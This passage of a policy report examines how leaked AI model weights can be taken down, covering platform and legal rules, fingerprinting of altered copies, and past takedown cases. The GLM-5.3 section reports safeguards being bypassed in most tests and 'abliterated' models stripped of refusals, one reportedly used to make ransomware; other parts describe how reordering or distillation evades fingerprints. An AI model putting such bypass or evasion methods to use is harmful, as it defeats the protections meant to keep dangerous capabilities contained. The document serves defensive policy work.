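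Regulation gave platforms little guidance at the time. The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in August 2023.

A request to remove leaked weights avoids much of this difficulty, because the moderator only has to check whether the developer released the file, rather than predict what people will do with the model. Gorwa and Veale found that platforms often prefer to add obstacles, such as a login page or a disabled demonstration, instead of removing a model. In 2022 Hugging Face's chief executive at first proposed this for GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, and staff discussed the case on a public page before blocking access. Such obstacles are less useful for leaked weights, because one download is enough to start new copies elsewhere.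 A public discussion would also attract more downloaders.

### Hugging Face's rules and ownership in late 2026

The platform's own rules are probably the quickest ground. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) define a model to include its weights, and users promise that they own, control or otherwise have the right to post what they upload. Someone who posts stolen weights breaks that promise whether or not weights are copyrightable. The terms also allow the company to remove content "at our sole discretion, if we have a concern".

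Hugging Face has a separate content policy, dated April 10, 2025, that was still in place on October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can disable content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a clause under which clear violations are "subject to immediate action". ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can also moderate models outside the listed categories case by case.

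These rules allow the company to act but don't oblige it to, and it has applied them unevenly. In 2023 it removed models that imitated Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, partly because a licence on the underlying software banned political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of President Biden stayed up. US officials can ask a platform to apply its rules but cannot coerce it into suppressing speech, a limit the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2024 in *NRA v. Vullo*.

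Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, its chief executive announced on September 3 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). He said the platform had more than 3 million models, about ten times the figure that Gorwa and Veale gave for August 2023. In October, the US Justice Department was reported to be asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The deal was still pending on December 4 and was expected to close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

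Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to models from every developer. But it also contributes the most models to the platform, so its decisions about a competitor's leaked weights could look self-interested. GitHub faced this problem in 2021, when it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. The removal angered security researchers, partly because Microsoft had bought GitHub three years earlier.

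### How quickly the platform would have to act

The DMCA and the DSA call for prompt action but set no deadline in hours for removing a file. Lawmakers have set stricter rules for two other kinds of material.

Under an EU regulation that has applied since June 2022, a platform must remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a member state's authority, which requires having somebody on duty at all hours. An authority that has never sent the platform an order before must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours in advance, except in emergencies. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

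The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

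Neither deadline applies to weights, but the difference between them would matter if either did. A user who started downloading a one-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second when the platform received the order could not finish within one hour, even if the model were compressed to half that size. In 48 hours, the same connection could download the full-size model 21 times. However, both deadlines run from the order or request, and the file may have been online for days by then.

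### After the removal

Disabling access to the file is better than deleting it immediately, because investigators may need it. The platform also has to disable earlier versions in the repository's history, duplicates in other accounts and any service that runs the model for users.

The uploader normally learns of a takedown request. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, Hugging Face reviews a copyright notice, informs the uploader and disables the content. The uploader can then send a counter-notice, and the file may go back up unless the claimant takes legal action within 14 US business days. American law requires a counter-notice to include the sender's name and address, which should deter a thief but perhaps not an activist who reposted the file on principle.

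The developer has less time than the deadline suggests, because it generally cannot sue over an American work until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. It should therefore apply for registration, and request fast handling, on the day it sends the notice. Users can complain to Hugging Face about decisions made under the platform's own rules, and then go to an independent dispute body under the DSA.

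Telling the uploader can also warn a suspect. The EU's terrorism regulation lets an authority keep a removal order secret for up to six weeks, and extend that once by up to six more, if an investigation requires it. No equivalent rule exists specifically for leaked weights, so police would have to rely on their general powers.

A request to preserve evidence should accompany the takedown request. Hugging Face commits in its terms to try to delete a user's content within 90 days after the user closes their account, although it can keep information for legal reasons. Besides the file, the useful records are the account details, the IP addresses used for the upload and the download logs, which may show who else has a copy. US authorities can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days and renew the request once. France can ask the United States to preserve records under the Budapest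 Convention on Cybercrime, which guarantees at least 60 days of preservation. Privacy law still limits which of these records the platform may hand over.

### When the host is abroad

Suppose the official finds another copy on ModelScope, the Chinese hosting platform that Alibaba launched in 2022. China's courts and regulators have the most direct power over the platform because China is the host state, even if China is neither the state of origin nor one of the notified states.

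Under Article 1195 of China's Civil Code, a person whose rights a platform's user has infringed can send the platform a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The platform must forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deletion. The Code lists trade secrets among the objects of intellectual property, so this procedure may cover stolen weights better than the DMCA does. It is unclear whether ModelScope would accept a notice about an American company's model, especially if Chinese developers found the model useful.

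| Ground | Who can invoke it | What changes if the host is in China |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Developer or its agent | The notice must follow Chinese rules; the DMCA's penalties matter only if the host can be sued in the United States |
| Trade secret law | Developer in a civil case; state of origin through prosecution | Developer can send a notice or sue in China |
| DSA notice | Anyone | Applies only if the platform offers its service in the EU |
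| DSA order | Court or authority of an EU member state | Hard to enforce if the platform has no staff or assets in the EU |
| Export control | State whose rules cover the weights | State of origin may claim jurisdiction but needs other leverage to enforce it |
| Platform's own rules | Anyone can report; the platform decides | Depends on the platform's terms and, in practice, on the host state's attitude |

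Even friendly countries do not always enforce one another's orders. In 2017, in a case that began with the theft of a Canadian company's trade secrets, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove the thief's websites from its search results worldwide. Later that year, a federal court in California relied on Section 230 to block enforcement of the order in the United States. A worldwide takedown order from France could fail in the same way, so it would be safer to ask American authorities to act under their own law.

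Some model-sharing services have no company that could receive a removal request. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, whose creators used peer-to-peer technology specifically to prevent moderation.

### Is copyright the wrong tool for a security problem?

Apart from the doubt about authorship, Henderson and Lemley object more broadly that treating weights as a kind of property discourages good-faith research and restricts competition. They argue that legislation should instead separate harmful uses of AI from legitimate ones. A copyright notice also has the same effect whether the model is harmless or could help someone design a pathogen, and the developer decides whether to send it. A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing leak from investors might not send one, even when the public needs the file removed.

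One advantage of using copyright is that the takedown procedure already exists. Platforms have forms and staff for it, and a developer can send a notice within an hour of finding the file, whereas a new law can take years. A private notice also avoids giving a government the power to decide what people may publish. Even if the uploader disputes the claim with a counter-notice, an American platform normally waits at least ten business days before restoring the file, which gives the developer time to seek a court order on stronger legal grounds.

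That makes copyright a reasonable stopgap, but only for a developer that honestly believes it owns the weights, because the DMCA makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement liable for damages. It is a poor permanent solution because, if courts recognized copyright in weights to help with leaks, the protection could last 95 years or more, and companies could use it against researchers and competitors uninvolved in any theft. For now, the French official would do better to start with Hugging Face's terms and proof that the file is stolen, and to ask a judge for an order if the platform hesitates.

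## How can a platform recognise a leaked model that has been altered?

After a hosting platform removes a leaked file, other users may upload it again, and many of the new copies will differ from the original. People compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, train them further on their own data or merge them with other models. Most do this for ordinary reasons, but any of these changes gives the file a different checksum, so the platform can't recognise the copy by comparing checksums.

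### Exact matches

The checksums on Hugging Face are cryptographic hashes, which are 256 bits long under the common SHA-256 standard. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a match is close to proof that the files are identical.

Changing one bit of a one-terabyte file flips about half the bits in its 256-bit hash. A platform therefore cannot tell from two different hashes whether the files differ by one bit or have nothing in common. Comparing hashes is still the right first step, because it takes very little computation and catches everyone who reposts the file unchanged.

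### Similarity between weights

To find altered copies, a platform has to compare the numbers themselves. Suppose four of a model's weights are (0.12, -0.53, 0.31, 0.88), and someone compresses the model by rounding every weight to steps of 0.25. The result is (0, -0.5, 0.25, 1.0). All four numbers have changed, so the new hash is unrelated to the old one. But the two lists still point in nearly the same direction, which cosine similarity measures. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists:

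1.2225 / (1.080 × 1.146) ≈ 0.99.

A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. Four numbers could produce a high score by chance, but with millions of numbers, unrelated models score close to 0. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared the open-weight model Mistral-7B with a copy compressed to about 4 bits per weight. The copy scored 0.998, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

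This comparison fails if the weights are in a different order. A model's layers consist of units called neurons, and the order in which the file lists them is arbitrary. If that order changes consistently throughout the file, the model gives exactly the same answers. But if the four weights above appear as (0.88, 0.12, -0.53, 0.31), their cosine similarity to the original falls to 0.13. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a family of changes that preserve a model's behaviour, including rescaling, where some weights grow and others shrink to compensate.

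Other changes do affect behaviour. Further training changes the weights, and merging combines the weights of several models. Some derivatives have a different number of layers. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. Most fingerprinting methods are designed for models with the same structure, so they cannot compare these two.

### Fingerprints from the weights

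Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to check which models on Hugging Face descend from which others. Uploaders can leave out a model's parent, and more than 60% of models there have no parent listed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. It always samples the same positions, so it can compare any two models of the same shape number by number. It also compares some smaller parts of the model, how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, and the singular values of the weight matrices, which stay the same when someone reorders neurons.

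Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose makers had documented their origin. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for 13 of them, and it gave no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small enough that a tool with a true false-match rate of almost 3% could still have made no errors. The other two models were known hard cases. The tool found no match for SOLAR because of the extra layers, and it gave no verdict on a model compressed in a format it could not unpack, although it still ranked the true parent first.

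The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. If a merge is 60% one model and 40% another, the sampled weights are mixed in the same proportions, which a standard regression can recover. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method works only if the true parents are among the candidates, so a platform looking for a leaked model would first need a fingerprint of that model.

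Deliberate reordering would defeat three of modelDNA's four measurements. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, avoid this problem by measuring what the layers do. They run the model on 200 texts and record the list of numbers, h, that each layer passes to the next. For each layer they then compute the relative size of the change,

‖h(after) − h(before)‖ / ‖h(before)‖,

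where the double bars mean length. A list has the same length in any order (the four weights above have a length of 1.08 either way), so reordering does not affect the fingerprint. Two further measurements record how this ratio varies between neighbouring layers and how far the numbers have moved from their starting point.

Tang and colleagues tried the method on 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. It classified all 770 correctly. On nearly the same pairs, two older methods that compare weights missed 6% and 8% of the related pairs. Three methods that compare the models' internal numbers directly found every related pair but also wrongly matched 71% to 100% of the unrelated ones. One reason for the false matches is that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. Another is a statistical bias. With 200 texts, the usual similarity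 measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, and 0.001 after correction.

The choice of method matters a great deal. Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on one public benchmark, setting each to wrongly match 1% of unrelated model pairs. The weakest found 37.4% of the related pairs, and the strongest, their own, found all of them. They concede that some combinations of changes might still escape it. Their method's perfect score deserves some suspicion because they ran the comparison themselves, and most of the tests used models far smaller than the trillion-parameter models a leading company might lose.

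### Testing whether two models are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures how likely a false match is, which a similarity score does not directly do. Developers start training from random numbers, so if two models are independent, the 17th neuron of one has no particular connection to the 17th neuron of the other. In a derivative, the 17th neuron usually corresponds to the 17th neuron of the original model. The test shuffles the neurons of one model many times and checks whether their original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the models are independent, the chance that the original order matches better than all of 99 shuffled orders is 1 in 100. This chance is called the p-value, and a faster version of the test can produce much smaller p-values.

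The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture. It worked even for a model that developers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. With the faster version, the p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent, below about 10^-308.

The guarantee against false matches holds for any suspect model, so an uploader who reorders the neurons can cause a miss but cannot make an innocent model match. Zhu and colleagues reduced such misses with a second version that first matches up corresponding neurons. It also found all the related pairs, and its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. This is good evidence that its p-values are valid, but not a mathematical guarantee. The second version still recognized a derivative after the researchers had replaced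 and retrained any one of the derivative's 32 main processing blocks.

With either version, a positive result shows only that two models share some history, not whether one was derived from the other or both from a third. This is a serious limitation when identifying leaks. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B, which Meta had published. A platform that removed everything related to Miqu would therefore also remove lawful derivatives of Llama.

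Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found a similar problem with models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, earlier fingerprints often failed to distinguish such related models from independent ones. Their own measure, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, separated the groups more clearly. A developer that publishes small models and keeps its largest one secret would need this precision.

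### Fingerprints through an API

If someone runs a leaked model on their own server and sells access, outsiders can see only its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests such a model with multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 questions from a pool of 3,000 that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model does not. Correct answers would be poor evidence because many good models give them. It then puts the same questions to the suspect model, rotating the order of the options, and counts how often the model makes the same mistakes. In one example, a derivative of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

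Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1% in a test on 56 models and 770 pairs. Four rival methods found between 7% and 19%, but much of that gap came from differences in how the models received their prompts. When every model got plain prompts, Stemma found 89.8% and the best rival found 81.6%. Nobody has yet tested Stemma against an operator who is trying to avoid recognition.

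A developer can also check a suspect model against its training records. Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model's memorisation of the training texts follows the order in which the developer used them. If the developer shuffled its data, an independent model should show no such pattern, so this test also has a provable false-match rate. In trials on over 40 derivatives, the p-value was at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases. The test needs between 100,000 and several million tokens of queries, which the operator of a private service might notice or block. The developer can run it without showing its data to anyone, but outsiders could not then check the result.

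Services often report how many tokens a prompt contains. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether those counts reveal a model's family, and the method failed. It was perfect on the models used to develop it, but on models set aside for the final test, it could judge only half of the pairs, and among those, it recognized only half of the related ones. A platform should therefore set its threshold for a match in advance and test it on new models before it removes anything.

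### What happened with the Christchurch video

Platforms have shared hashes of terrorist content for years. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database in which member companies exchange them. It holds cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which are based on how an image or video looks, so a slightly edited copy gets a similar hash. According to GIFCT, nobody can turn a hash back into the video, so members can share hashes without passing on the material.

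In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Up to 300,000 copies, or one in five, therefore got onto the site before Facebook removed them, and the figures exclude any copies it missed. Screen recordings were harder to detect, so Facebook also began matching the audio.

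Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct versions through the database. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* reported a later count of nearly 1,000 and described how altered copies returned to Facebook from other platforms, such as YouTube. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* still found copies on Facebook a year after the attack.

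Shared matching clearly stopped many uploads, but it did not fully remove the video from even one company's site. Leaked models would be easier to match in some ways. Far fewer people can alter a model than can film a screen, and one good weight fingerprint could cover many derivatives, whereas the video needed hundreds of entries. But a single surviving copy of a dangerous model matters more than one of a video.

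Matching can also remove the wrong material. Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* warned that platforms might delete news reports containing parts of the attack video, without enough transparency or control. Similarly, a platform matching models could remove a lawful derivative that shares an ancestor with the leaked model.

### A matching service for model weights

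No shared database for leaked weights appears to exist. The design below is inferred from GIFCT's example and the properties of the fingerprints.

The fingerprints would have to be useless for rebuilding the model. modelDNA's fingerprints contain a sample of real weights, about half a million for each type of matrix. That is far too few to run the model, but a developer may still refuse to share them. Tang and colleagues' fingerprint contains no weights. It consists of 19,200 measurements (32 × 200 × 3) for a model with 32 layers and 200 test texts. The texts must stay secret because the method's resistance to a determined attacker depends on it. Anyone with both the texts and the fingerprint could also check whether a file offered for sale was genuine, which would help a thief find buyers.

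For these reasons, one trusted organization should hold the fingerprints and run the comparisons, and platforms should receive only the results. The organization could be an industry body like GIFCT or a government testing institute. A hosting platform would be a poor choice if its owner competes with the developers. Developers would have to register their most dangerous models before any leak, because preparing a fingerprint afterwards would delay detection.

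The false-match threshold would need to be much stricter than in most research. Suppose 100 of the roughly three million models on Hugging Face derive from a leaked model, and the service finds 88% of them with a false-match rate of 1%. It would correctly flag 88 models and wrongly flag about 30,000, so only about one flag in 340 would be right. Ruling out models of the wrong size or type would help a lot, but probably not enough to justify automatic removal.

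In a better procedure, the service would use a quick scan to select suspicious uploads, and the platform would hold only those. The developer would then run Zhu and colleagues' exact test on its own servers, so it wouldn't have to share the original weights. With a threshold of one in a billion, testing all three million models would produce an average of 0.003 false matches. If the suspect model had a different architecture or reordered neurons, the developer would need the second version of the test, and a human reviewer should then look for other evidence. The service would also need fingerprints of the leaked model's lawful relatives, to avoid the problem with Miqu and Llama.

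An uploader should be able to appeal to someone other than the developer. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight measurements from Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party could repeat it. Secret fingerprints would make such disputes worse unless an independent reviewer could repeat the test. The uploader should at least learn the score, the usual range for unrelated models and the name of the suspected parent, and be able to submit training records in reply. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use a Stemma score as the sole basis for enforcement.

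### What no scan can see

A platform can scan only files that it stores and can read. If an uploader encrypts an archive, the platform cannot compare the weights inside with those of the leaked model, but it can still act on other evidence, such as a public post containing the password. It has no access to copies on private servers or home drives.

Weight comparisons also cannot detect distillation. A model trained on the leaked model's answers may have many of the same abilities, but it contains none of the original weights. Zhu and colleagues' test is designed to treat the two models as independent.

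If someone offers a leaked model to the public from a private server, behavioural tests can provide evidence of its origin, though shutting down the service is a separate problem. If a thief uses the model only internally, investigators have no file to scan and no answers to test, so a fingerprint can help only after they have found the copy by other means.

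## How well have past takedowns of models and other leaked files worked?

Companies and governments have tried several times to remove files that were already public. They often got a file off a particular platform, but they never eliminated it in the cases below. The number of downloads they prevented is harder to estimate because nobody published download counts from before and after a removal.

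### LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to all the models on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another instead of from a company's server. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

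Meta first disabled a personal download link it had issued, which the leaker had accidentally left in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, had found and publicized the link, and by his account Meta shut it off within two hours. He already had the weights, so he spent 90 minutes copying them to a storage service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The service charged nothing for downloads. At 9 cents per gigabyte, a common cloud price, each full download of the 235 gigabytes would have cost him about $21.

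Meta also sent takedown requests. About a week after the leak, Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had shared a notice of one request and cautioned users against uploading the weights. On March 20 an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, which had been public for at least 15 days. GitHub then took down 403 repositories, including Presser's and its forks (other users' copies, which GitHub keeps linked to the original).

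We can learn little about the weights from that number, because Presser's repository contained only a short script for downloading them from somewhere else. GitHub removed 403 copies of the script, but the notice did not affect the files at Cloudflare or the torrent.

In June 2023 two US senators complained to Meta that the full LLaMA model had appeared online within days (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*). A month later Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so it had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the old one. In August 2026 a Hugging Face page titled *llama 7b* still offered the smallest LLaMA model, nominally to approved users only. The page showed ten downloads in a month, probably more because many better free models were available by then than because of any takedown.

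### Miqu and WizardLM 2, 2024

Mistral responded differently when one of its models leaked. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and described it as an old model that Mistral had watermarked. He did not publicly demand its removal, and on the model's Hugging Face page he suggested only that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

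The Miqu upload stayed online, and other users soon converted it to other formats and merged it with other models. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had built Miqu on Meta's published Llama 2 and was about to release a better model. A developer whose strongest model had leaked could not assume it was safe to be as relaxed.

Microsoft acted much faster that April, when its researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required toxicity test. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. This was not a leak, since Microsoft had published the model itself, but it shows that deleting a file within hours can be too late to stop copies from spreading.

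### Claude Code, March 2026

The largest of these takedowns involved program code, and no weights leaked. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its tool for programming with AI, that included a file meant to stay internal. The file pointed to an archive with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that the code belonged to the software around Anthropic's models, such as the part that assembles their instructions.

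Users copied the code to GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice, and by the next day GitHub had disabled about 8,100 repositories. Jenkins' title mistakenly gives this as the number of notices. In all of 2025, GitHub processed only 2,661 notices, which affected 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

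Most of the 8,100 repositories should have stayed up. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the rest. The corrected request left out about 8,000 repositories, or 99%. Anthropic did not publish a review of each one, so this is an upper estimate of the wrongful removals. The correction also means that Anthropic removed far fewer copies than early reports suggested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, for example, repeated a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations.

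The mistake came from a shortcut in GitHub's procedure. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and list every fork, because a fork can differ a lot from its parent. But GitHub now disables a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the owner states that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the parent. It did so for Meta in 2023, and again in March 2025 for 438 repositories named in a notice from Anthropic (2025).

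In 2026 the network apparently included forks of a different repository, which Anthropic itself had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) named developers whose forks contained none of the leaked code. One had only edited a set of instructions for the tool, and another's copy contained only examples, documentation and similar files. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it.

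GitHub's statistics do not suggest that such mistakes are common. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* reports that users contested, or senders retracted, only 41 of the more than 2,000 notices that GitHub processed in 2024, and that 103 repositories stayed online as a result. But many users may not bother to contest a notice, or may be afraid to. The number of notices also does not show how much damage one notice can do. Anthropic's single correction covered almost 80 times as many repositories as all the contested and retracted notices of 2024.

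For a dangerous model, disabling a few thousand innocent repositories for a day might be acceptable, provided the platform restores them as quickly as GitHub could here. In this case, many of the affected developers were prominent and complained loudly on social media, and the sender admitted its mistake. A developer with a small following who faces a less cooperative claimant could easily wait the ten business days or more that the formal procedure takes.

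Even the corrected takedown did not contain the leak. Overnight, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, this version, Claw-Code, collected 100,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in one day, the fastest rise in the site's history. It was still online when Jenkins wrote a month later. She doubts that it is legally an independent work, but no court has compared the two programs. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* adds that direct copies spread to decentralized platforms, where a single takedown request could not cover them all.

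Leaked weights would be harder to share and to rewrite than Claude Code's source. The LLaMA download was nearly 4,000 times larger than the 59.8-megabyte file that Anthropic shipped, and fewer people can store and pass on something that size. Nobody could rewrite weights overnight, as Jin did with the code. The closest equivalent, distillation, takes much longer and usually loses some ability. But people could use the weights directly, whereas Claude Code's source was of little use without access to a model.

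### Models that were never secret

Platforms have also removed models that were public from the start. These cases are useful because a platform would use the same staff and tools to contain leaked weights.

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Other developers have removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and published the resulting "abliterated" versions.

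In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down one abliterated version of GLM-5.3, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found no public explanation of who, if anyone, had requested the takedown, and the company did not answer his questions. GLM-5.3 had been public for at least two weeks by then. In November the same uploader still had another abliterated version on the site, which the uploader claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept some conditions before downloading it. The makers of a version from a different uploader described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

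Hugging Face therefore removed one label but left nearly the same capability easily available. This might be a defensible reading of its content policy, which bans models designed for attacks but not every model without safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, argues that the process merely makes a model answer questions. But the removal did almost nothing to contain the capability. In July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", so moderators would have needed a much broader rule, or a fingerprint of GLM-5.3, to make much difference.

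The Civitai case involved far more models and a different problem. People had used some of the image-generation models shared on the site to make pornographic images of real people without their consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models made to recreate real people's likenesses. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed their files.

Users spent the notice period before Civitai's ban organizing an archive on the chat service Discord. They downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found more than 5,000. It isn't known what share of the banned models this was. Some people who had browsed Civitai probably never found the new copies, so the ban may well have reduced casual use. But the advance warning, which seems fair to uploaders who had broken no rule before, gave the archivists the time they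 needed. A platform removing leaked weights has no reason to give such a warning.

### The 3D-printed pistol, 2013

The oldest comparison, which doesn't involve AI, is the State Department's export-control order to Defense Distributed. In May 2013 the Texas group published plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. A member of the group told Forbes that people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days.

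The State Department's letter is dated May 8, only days after the files went online, which is quick for a government agency. But by the time the group complied, the files were also on the Pirate Bay, a well-known index of torrents. Even if an order had taken effect after one hour, people would already have downloaded the files about 2,000 times, based on the average rate over those two days.

In 2018 the State Department settled the group's lawsuit and agreed to let it publish the plans again. Several states then won a court order blocking publication. By then, the plans had been available elsewhere for five years.

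The download figure comes from the publisher, who had an interest in reporting a high number, and most people who downloaded the plans surely never printed a gun. The Liberator files were also tiny, so a leaked model would spread more slowly at first, but anyone with suitable hardware could start using it the day they downloaded it.

### Fewer downloads, delay or elimination

A takedown can reduce casual downloads by people who would use the file if it were easy to find, delay people who are determined to get it, or eliminate the file. The table gives a judgement of each case on these three points.

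| Case | First removal | Fewer casual downloads? | Delay for determined users? | Elimination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta's link within two hours of its publication; GitHub after at least 15 days | Probably, but unmeasured | Hours at most | No |
| Miqu | None requested publicly | No | No | No |
| WizardLM 2 | Within hours, by Microsoft itself | Probably, but unmeasured | Little, because others re-uploaded it | No |
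| Claude Code | Within about a day | Probably for direct copies; the rewrite offset this | Little | No |
| GLM-5.3 version | Weeks after the original model's release | Hardly, because similar models stayed up | No | No |
| Civitai models | After an announced period | Probably, but unmeasured | Little for those who joined the archive | No |
| Liberator plans | Within days | Possibly, after 100,000 downloads | Little, because other sites had copies | No |

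The evidence that takedowns reduce casual downloads is plausible but indirect. PiunikaWeb found that direct copies of Claude Code had become harder to find, and that attackers were planting suspicious software packages for developers who tried to compile the leaked code. Once the best-known copy of a file is gone, a casual user has to trust a stranger's upload, and some will decide against it. This fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s view that removal is a significant barrier for many casual users, but none of these cases shows even roughly what share of them it stops.

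Comparing LLaMA, whose developer sent takedown notices, with Miqu, whose developer apparently did not, cannot settle this either. The models differed in size and usefulness, and nobody tracked downloads of either one across all the sites that hosted it. Hosting platforms could provide much better evidence by publishing a removed model's daily downloads up to its removal, along with downloads of any copies they found later.

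The LLaMA case allows a rough estimate of how long a takedown can delay downloaders. Presser recorded in the repository's notes that the fast link delivered all the weights in 98 minutes, while the torrent would have taken about six hours. If Meta had cut off the link and nobody had mirrored the files, a downloader would have been delayed by a little over four hours. At the same speeds (40 and 11 megabytes per second), a one-terabyte model would take about 7 hours from the fast source and 25 from the torrent, a difference of 18 hours. Torrents often get faster as more people join, so the real delay could be shorter.

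None of these cases suggests that takedowns can eliminate a leaked file. They are a biased sample, however, because journalists write about files that spread. If a developer found a leaked model with three downloads and the platform removed it before anyone passed it on, there would probably be no article about it. Elimination may therefore be possible in the first minutes or hours of an obscure upload, which is a good reason to have contacts and checksums ready in advance. Nothing in the record suggests that takedown requests can remove every copy once thousands of people have the file.

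### Do takedowns draw attention to the file?

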